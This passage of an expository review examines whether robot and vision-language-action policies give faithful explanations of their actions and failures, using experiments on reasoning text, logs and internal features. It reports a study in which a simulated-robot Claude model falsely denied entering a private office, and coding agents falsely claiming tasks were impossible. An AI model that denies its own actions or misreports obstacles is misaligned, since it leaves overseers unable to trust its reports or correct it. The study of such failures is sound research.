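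They also distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance but need not be faithful. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of VLAs that drive cars, from before and after training that rewarded staying close to an expert's path. For each of 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning differed and whether each fitted the scene. The newer version often stayed closer to the expert's path even where its reasoning was no better, and sometimes where it was worse. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because here the researchers only compared existing outputs and didn't change the reasoning.

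Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm policy that writes new reasoning before every ten steps of movement, on ten simulated tabletop tasks. A program swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "stove" might become "cream cheese box". They ran each combination 600 times and counted a run as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success compared with both left intact |
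|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong objects | 20.8 points lower |
| Wrong objects | Written by the robot from the wrong instruction | 85.8 points lower |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 38.0 points lower |

Restoring the correct reasoning while the instruction was still wrong recovered 47.8 points, so the reasoning text does affect what this robot does. In one run, the robot was correctly told to turn on the stove, but the altered reasoning referred to the cream cheese box, and the arm picked up the box.

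But the top row of the table also shows the robot ignoring its reasoning. Its success rate can't fall below zero, so it succeeded in at least 85.8% of the untouched runs, and therefore in at least 65% of the runs where its reasoning named the wrong objects. In those successful runs, anyone who was given the written reasoning as an explanation would have read about an object the robot wasn't acting on. Most of the substituted names were of objects that weren't on the table, which may be why the robot so often followed the instruction instead.

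Trinh and colleagues found that altered reasoning did the most damage in tasks where one scene allowed many goals and only language could determine which one to pursue. It did less damage where the scene made the task obvious. A kitchen allows many goals at once, so a household robot's reasoning might matter more than it does on most benchmarks. The effect of reasoning also varies between policies. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which another VLA, GraspVLA, received instructions that didn't match its reasoning. It carried out the task in its reasoning 94.2% of the time and never carried out the task in its instruction.

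In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the driving policy Alpamayo 1.5 and on DeepThinkVLA, but they replaced mistaken reasoning with correct reasoning. In one scene, a car driven by Alpamayo was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, and the policy generated reasoning for accelerating because the light for traffic going straight was green. When they corrected the reasoning about the arrow, the car slowed toward a stop, and its distance from the correct path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 meters. In another scene, DeepThinkVLA generated reasoning in which its robot arm was already holding the cream cheese, though the arm was still reaching for it. Correcting this error hardly changed the arm's movements.

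The difference held up on a larger scale. Karnik and colleagues built a program that predicts whether a half-written piece of reasoning will turn out correct, and steers the policy toward better wording if not. Claude Opus 5 judged the results:

| | Correct before | Correct after | Effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's reasoning | 75.9% | 90.0% | 30.4% fewer collisions on difficult routes |
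| Arm's claims about whether it holds something | 69.3% | 90.2% | Task success largely unchanged |
| Arm's claims about what to do next | 68.8% | 85.9% | Task success largely unchanged |

The scenes came from a set in which the policies had contradicted themselves, so ordinary error rates are probably lower. Even so, a robot arm that is wrong in three out of ten claims about its own grip can't be relied on to report that it has dropped a pot. It might keep writing, all the way to the stove, that it is carrying the pot. Correcting the text wouldn't necessarily make the arm go back for the pot, because the text may not affect its movements.

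DeepThinkVLA therefore followed its reasoning in one study and largely ignored it in the other, most likely because the studies changed different things. Karnik and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the policy responds to the names of objects in its reasoning but not to the order of the steps, to spatial terms or to whether the words make sense. So the policy's reasoning may be faithful about which object the robot is targeting but unfaithful about whether the robot is holding it. Describing all of a robot's explanations as faithful or unfaithful is probably too coarse.

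The choice of test also matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. The results of these tests vary between tasks and models, and the thesis considers how to check faithfulness an open problem. Replacing the text is among the better tests because researchers change something and observe the effect. However, the replacement can be unlike anything the policy would write, and the policy's reaction may then reveal little about ordinary runs. Trinh and colleagues reduced this risk in their main comparison by putting back reasoning that the policy had written for the correct instruction.

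An explanation based on a robot's written plan can also mislead when the plan is right but the movements don't match it. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, then picked up the cream cheese. On tasks like those in its training, the written plans were right every time, and most failures happened because the movements didn't carry them out. An explainer that read the plan would report that the robot was trying to pick up the soup, and a person would conclude that it had fumbled. That person could be right, but Wu and colleagues note that the movements can also serve a different subgoal from the one in the plan.

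Their remedy is to have the policy propose several movement sequences, simulate where each would lead, and let a VLM choose the one that best fits the written plan. This improved success by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that recombined familiar skills. It also makes the written plan a better guide to the robot's behavior, because the method changes the behavior to fit the plan.

### A robot that denied what it had done

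In the cases so far, the false account came from a system that had no good access to the truth. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) reports a different kind of case. The study gave the five latest generally available Claude models six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then as tasks in which the models controlled a simulated robot.

The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in written tests, but when they controlled a robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

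Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to bring out failures, and caution that the rates don't reflect how often such failures would happen in real use. The figure of 62 also combines runs in which the model knew with runs in which it only suspected, and a flat denial is more clearly dishonest when the model knew. The result does show that a current model can give a false account of its robot's behavior while holding information suggesting otherwise.

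That separates the denial from confabulation, and from an honest mistake. Suppose a person asks the kitchen robot whether it dropped the pot:

| | What the robot has to go on | Its answer | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A faulty touch sensor that still registers the pot | "No, I'm holding it" | Repairing the sensor |
| Confabulation | Nothing about the pot after the sink | "No, I put it on the stove" | Access to the log, or permission to answer "I don't know" |
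| False denial | A recording of the drop | "No" | A log that someone else reads |

Better records should reduce a robot's confabulation, since it would have fewer gaps to fill. They would help much less with false denials, because the robot that denied the drop already had the recording. Reducing false denials would require a record that the robot can't omit or alter, and a person or program that checks it.

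A denial also does its damage earlier than a wrong reason, which at least leaves the person aware that the robot failed. Someone who hears "No, I didn't go into the office" has no failure to explain, so they won't ask why the robot ignored the boundary or whether its map marks the room as private. A person who missed the failure, as many did in the study by Violette and colleagues, would be falsely reassured by the one source that could have corrected them.

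### What a false reason does to the repair

The harm is clearest when the wrong fix seems to work. Suppose a worn finger pad makes the robot drop the pot in one run out of five. The robot's explanation is that the handle was wet, so the person starts drying it every morning. This does nothing for the pad, but the next three runs will still all succeed with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, and the person may then conclude that the problem is solved. It would take 14 successes in a row before the probability of such a streak with the worn pad fell below 5% (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04). Few people would keep count that long, and the pad would keep wearing in the meantime.

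Without an explanation, the same person might have looked at the gripper. A false explanation can therefore leave them worse off than none, particularly if it makes them more certain. The reactive explanations that LeMasurier and colleagues tested made people more certain, and those explanations were true. A false one that named a specific cause would presumably be at least as persuasive.

The wrong fix can also cause new problems. A person who is told that the arm was moving too fast may lower its speed limit, and every later task will take longer. A person who is told that the robot chose the glass because the mug looked dirty may add a rule about clean mugs, which will then interact with the policy's actual behavior.

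An unfaithful explanation can still help a person who just wants the robot to boil water, because it can point to a remedy that works. People often fix things at home with a wrong theory of what broke. Suppose the robot reports that it couldn't see the mug behind a box, when it actually saw the mug but couldn't reach past the box. The person moves the box, and the robot fetches the mug.

Some results from REFLECT support the reply. When Liu and colleagues had an LLM write the summaries, more correction plans worked than explanations were correct, so some plans must have worked without a correct explanation. However, many plans also worked with no explanation, so the incorrect explanations may have done no harm. The planner, an LLM, also had the final scene and the goal, so it may have been able to plan correctly despite a bad explanation. A person who hears the explanation from another room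 can't check it against the scene.

How well the reply holds seems to depend on what the person is going to change. If they will move an object, refill a pot or replace a part, they need an explanation that is correct about that item, and the robot's reasons hardly matter. It is also quite possible for a false explanation to lead them to the right repair by luck, because one action often removes several obstacles at once.

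People who want to fix a robot by correcting its objective or its reasoning need explanations that give the real reasons for its failure. Trinh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, in which rewriting a robot's reasoning in line with human feedback raised its success rate on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Such corrections work only where the reasoning controls the robot's movements. When Karnik and colleagues improved a robot arm's claims about its grip, the arm did no better, and a person correcting those claims would have been changing a part of the system that didn't control the gripper.

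A false explanation that leads to a successful repair by luck is also less likely to help with the next failure. Moving the box lets the robot get the mug today, but the person now wrongly believes that the robot has trouble seeing. If the mug is at the back of an empty shelf tomorrow, in full view but out of reach, they will turn on a lamp, which won't help.

A person can sometimes test a robot's stated reason without opening up the robot, by changing the thing it cites. Foutter and colleagues do this with edited pictures. If a car changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason, it should stay in its lane when the tree is edited out. A person can run the same test on the robot that turns off the burner "because the water was boiling" by giving it a fuller pot. If it still turns off the burner at eight minutes, when the water is only lukewarm, its explanation was false. The test is easy,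 but the person has to doubt the explanation before running it, and they have little reason to doubt a plausible one.

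## Tying explanations to the robot's records

An explanation is grounded if a reader can trace every claim in it to an entry in the robot's records. Software could check this before a person hears the explanation. For "the pot slipped because the handle was wet", it would find a log entry for the drop at 00:36 but nothing about water on the handle, so only the claim that the pot slipped is grounded.

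A grounded explanation is based on the robot's log, so it may not accurately describe what happened in the kitchen or why the policy acted as it did. For example, the handle may have been wet even though the log doesn't show it, because the robot had no sensor for moisture. The log may also contain errors, so an explanation that matches it can still be wrong.

### Four ways to ground an explanation

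| Method | What a person might hear about the dropped pot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model rewords only facts that other software has computed | "The pot fell at 00:36, on the way to the stove." | It leaves out any cause the software doesn't compute |
| The model cites a time-stamped entry for each claim | "The pot fell (00:36) because the arm was moving fast (00:35)." | Both entries exist, but neither shows that the speed caused the drop |
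| A program checks each claim against the log afterwards | "The pot fell at 00:36. The handle may have been wet, but I have no record of that." | A strict checker would delete a true cause that no sensor recorded |
| The model may answer that the record doesn't settle the cause | "The pot fell at 00:36. I can't tell whether my grip was weak or the handle was slippery." | The model may give this answer when the record does settle it, or fail to give it when it doesn't |

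Causal claims are a problem for all of them, because no log entry records that one event caused another. An explanation that kept strictly to the log would therefore often leave out the cause.

A log of events can still prevent some bad diagnoses. *Skeptic* (2026) studies coding agents that develop robot skills and sometimes report that a step is impossible. With an earlier system, ASPIRE, the agents made this claim on an average of 21 of 60 tasks. An average of 19.5 of those claims were false, because some version of the system could do the task reliably. Skeptic adds a log of physical events. In one task, the log showed that the arm's descent had stopped against a surface, and the agent tried again from a clear direction and succeeded. The lower-scoring Skeptic run still produced 11 false claims, while the higher-scoring ASPIRE run produced 17.

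Models don't reliably use an option to say that the cause of a failure is unknown. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* gave six fairly small open models a list of possible causes that ended with "cannot be determined". The researchers then moved that option to the top of the list for six combinations of model and failure type. In three of them, the rate at which the models chose it fell from between 78% and 100% to between 0% and 6%. The models were mostly responding to the order of the options, although two of them kept refusing to diagnose failed grasps regardless of the option's position.

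The paper therefore bases the decision on measured accuracy. Let p be the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 including the second attempt, and a question to a person costs 3. If the person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and is wrong otherwise, the expected costs are

acting: 11 − 10p

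asking: 6 − 1.5p.

Asking and acting are equally good at p ≈ 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask (5.4 against 7.0), and one that is right 80% of the time should act (3.0 against 4.8). These figures are invented, but a designer could measure p for each type of failure and have the robot admit uncertainty whenever p is too low. *CoreSense* (2026) also takes the decision away from the model by checking whether evidence from different sources agrees and is sufficient before authorizing a recommendation.

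### Showing the model only the path behind an action

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, restrict what the language model sees. Their method explains a policy that nobody can read, using only records of the situations it met and the actions it took:

1. Train a decision tree, a branching series of tests, to choose the same actions as the policy.
2. For the action in question, follow the tree from top to bottom and keep only the tests along that path.
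3. Turn the path into text with a template, and give it to an LLM with a description of the task and a few examples.

Tests missing from a path are also informative. If an agent can see rubble but its path tests only which rooms are unexplored, the LLM can infer that the agent is ignoring the rubble for now.

The researchers tried this in a simulated search of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. The agents either dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, explored every room first, or followed a fixed route and ignored everything. GPT-4 explained individual moves from three kinds of input:

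| What GPT-4 received | Recognized a fixed route | Invented something about a fixed route | Recognized exploring first, when the move fitted either strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path through the tree | 80% | 5% | 90% |
| Examples of the agent's past behavior | 5% | 57% | 0% |
| Only the current situation | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to explain the agent's actions as attempts to rescue people as quickly as possible. These explanations were plausible, because a sensible rescuer would act that way, but they were wrong about the agent's reasons. Adding examples of past behavior sometimes made the explanations worse, apparently because GPT-4 gave more cautious explanations when it had less information.

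Depending on the situation, up to 15% of the explanations based on the path still contained something invented. The path also revealed the agent's strategy better than its destination. When an exploring agent was heading for a distant room, only 25% of the explanations named the right room. Most of the accuracy figures are based on only 20 explanations each. The method needs inputs already stated as facts, such as "room 7 is unexplored", so it wouldn't work directly on a VLA that receives camera images.

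### Whether people notice invented facts

Zhang and colleagues also asked 40 people to compare pairs of explanations and choose the more helpful one, which gave 1,106 answers. People preferred the path-based explanations to those based on examples and to the template's own wording, and they didn't prefer a human expert's explanations to the path-based ones. About half of the explanations based on examples contained an invented fact or faulty reasoning, but people rated those no lower than the rest.

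People may not notice when an explanation contains invented details, or they may not care. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, asked 29 participants to mark anything false or illogical in the explanations. The odds that a participant marked an explanation were 1.62 times as high when it contained an invention, but this association was not statistically significant. The study reports only this odds ratio for the result, not a detection rate.

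The result is less certain than the researchers' conclusion that people can't reliably detect inventions. The standard error they report implies a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 10, which is compatible with people being quite good at it. Combined with the earlier ratings, the result is still a reason not to rely on the listener as the only check. These participants could also compare an explanation with the agent's movements, which they saw on a map.

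Other results from the same study suggest that people judge explanations generously. Participants predicted the agent's next move significantly better with path-based explanations than with example-based ones, but didn't significantly prefer the path-based ones. In interviews, some said that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but could have been valid for a different one. This time participants did prefer the human expert's explanations to the path-based ones.

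### Deriving what was unusual from rules

*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws conclusions using an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules for deriving new facts. The LLM only rewords them.

The robot and a person inspected trays of 12 computer drives together. For each of 18 runs, the software computed the time taken, the number of inspections and how often the robot was unsure and needed the person to look again. For each property, it found the shortest interval that contained at least 68% of the values, or 13 of the 18. A value inside the interval counts as typical, and a run is typical only if all three of its values are.

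If 13 of 18 boil-water runs took between six and eight minutes, a run of 15 minutes would be atypical, and the robot could report that without anyone having set a limit. But the rule labels values as atypical even when nothing is wrong. Unless some values are tied, five of the 18 runs will fall outside the interval for each property, even if every run went smoothly. The rule also treats a consistent mistake as normal, so if a robot fills every pot to the brim, that water level counts as typical.

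The ontology compared all 153 pairs of runs at three levels of detail. At the most detailed level, its accounts averaged 1,789 words, which the LLM cut to 132. The LLM's versions were also easier to read at the two more detailed levels, according to a formula based on word and sentence length. In one case, though, the LLM produced 941 words that were almost unreadable.

To check that the meaning had survived, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in each original and its shorter version. The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure ignores word order, so "run A was faster than run B" and "run B was faster than run A" get a score of 1. Preserving the facts is the main reason for using an ontology, and this measure can't show that the LLM did so. Checking each number and comparison against the original would be a better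 test, and the rules make that easy to automate. The study compared completed inspections, not failures, and no users judged the explanations.

### A flight recorder for robots

All of these methods need a good log to trace claims to. The draft standard for an "ethical black box" began with a 2017 proposal by Winfield and Jirotka, who wanted to help investigators find out how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the idea and called for an industry standard, but left open what the box should record, how often, for how long, and how to protect people's privacy.

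Winfield and colleagues answer some of these questions in their 2022 draft standard, version 0.1, which they published to invite comments. When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest entries. They suggest recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds by default, and camera pictures every ten seconds or less often.

Taking a picture every ten seconds might be too slow for the dropped pot. The recorder would have a picture of the pot under the tap at 00:30 and one of an empty gripper at 00:40. It would have the sound that placed the drop at 00:36 only if the manufacturer had chosen to record the microphone. An investigator could still narrow down the time without the sound, but the records would show little about how the pot fell.

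Data must flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't interfere with the robot. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break this rule if it read its own recorder to answer people's questions. Separate software that reads a copy of the records might avoid this problem, and would also help when a robot's answers wrongly deny something it did.

But the robot still supplies the entries, including any reasons for its decisions. If those reasons came from a VLA's written reasoning, an explanation could cite them accurately and still be unfaithful, because such reasoning doesn't always control the movements. The draft's checksum wouldn't detect this. It can reveal accidental damage to an entry, but its type of code doesn't protect against deliberate changes.

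### When the record contains a perception error

Suppose the robot's software mistakes the dark fingers of the gripper for the pot's handle. After the robot drops the pot, the log still lists the pot as in the gripper, and at 00:44 it lists the pot as on the fourth burner. The explanation "I put the pot on the fourth burner at 00:44" is then fully grounded in the log but false, and a person who finds the burner empty will wonder who took the pot.

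Hu and colleagues report that their simulated robot recorded a dartboard as a headset. The same control program succeeded in 63% of runs with the robot's own measurements and in 83% with the simulator's exact values, so errors in the record can greatly reduce the success rate. Their records include the source, time and estimated error of each measurement. An explainer could use these to write "my camera showed the pot in my gripper", which stays true even if the pot was somewhere else and tells the person what to check.

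A second sensor, measuring the load on the robot's wrist, would reveal the mistake. When the pot fell, that load would have dropped by the weight of the pot and the water, whatever the camera showed.

Force readings might even show why the pot slipped. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, objects slipped out of a simulated gripper because the grip was too weak, the object was too heavy or its surface was too slippery. A classifier trained on force and gripper readings identified the cause 99% of the time, while the best one trained on camera images reached 55%. The simulator's images don't show differences in weight or friction, so the classifiers trained on them were bound to do worse. A real pot could also slip for reasons other than these three.

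An LLM may still fail to use the evidence. When the researchers summarized the force readings in ten lines of text, four of the six models did better than always guessing the most common cause, which would have been right 40% of the time. The best model was right only 54% of the time.

### When the policy leaves no reasons

After dropping the pot, the robot continued to the stove. If it runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), the log has pictures and joint positions from those eight seconds but no reason for continuing. No entry supports the explanation "I thought I was still holding the pot," even though it would sound natural.

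The missing evidence may be in the network's internal activity. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) present MIND in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a policy's internal activity as many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. It gives a feature a name such as "bowl grasped" if that description is true nearly every time the feature is active, and keeps the name only if this holds at least 90% of the time on runs not used to choose it. An LLM then writes a short note about a failure and may mention only the named concepts. If the feature for a grasp never became active, the LLM has to report that the policy didn't represent a grasp, which is different from the robot not grasping the bowl.

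With a feature for "pot held", MIND could test the reason attributed to the robot. If the feature stayed active after 00:36, the policy still represented the pot as in its gripper, and better sensing might help. If it switched off, the policy had detected the loss but hadn't learned to respond, and demonstrations of picking up a dropped pot would be a better repair.

A feature can accompany an event without influencing what the robot does, so Ahmed and colleagues forced individual features to stay on in simulation. For 12 of 14 movement features in one VLA, this made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In another VLA, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. The features did affect the arm's movements, but their names didn't always match the direction in which it moved.

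A note can match the robot's records and still misidentify the failure. For the first of these VLAs, 85% to 89% of the LLM's answers about the grasp, hold, placing and motion matched the record of active features, but its notes named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the main problem was what the record contained. On a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, the notes were right about 3 of 8 failures. The LLM often confused failing to grasp the lid with failing to put it in place, because the features for holding the lid had briefly become active in attempts where the robot never held it.

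A robot that runs on ordinary code, like the one built by Hu and colleagues, avoids much of this difficulty. Its log can show which rule triggered each action, and that rule is the actual reason for the action, even when a perception error triggered the rule.

### When the tree doesn't match the policy

When a policy has no written rules, a decision tree can supply them, but they may not be the rules the policy actually uses. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) say only that the agent "may have" used the rules on the path through the tree. Zhang and colleagues (2025) add that no explanation of this kind is guaranteed to match the real decision process, and argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

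An explanation that matches the robot's records can still mislead someone who changes the robot's surroundings. Suppose the tree for the kitchen robot contains the rule "at the stove, lower the arm", but the policy actually lowers the arm ten seconds after picking up the pot. The trip took ten seconds in every recorded run, so the tree predicts every action correctly. After the pot falls, the robot lowers its empty gripper at 00:44 and explains, "I lowered my arm because I had reached the stove." The log and the path through the tree both support this. A person who believes it might move the robot to a larger kitchen, where the ten seconds would run out before the robot reached the stove and it would let go of the pot halfway across the floor.

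Comparing the tree's choices with the policy's can reveal a mismatch only in situations where they differ, and here they never do. Replaying the task with one thing changed would create such a situation. If the robot starts twice as far from the stove and still lowers its arm after ten seconds, the explanation was unfaithful. This test takes one extra run in a simulator, and at home it would be wise to use an empty pot.
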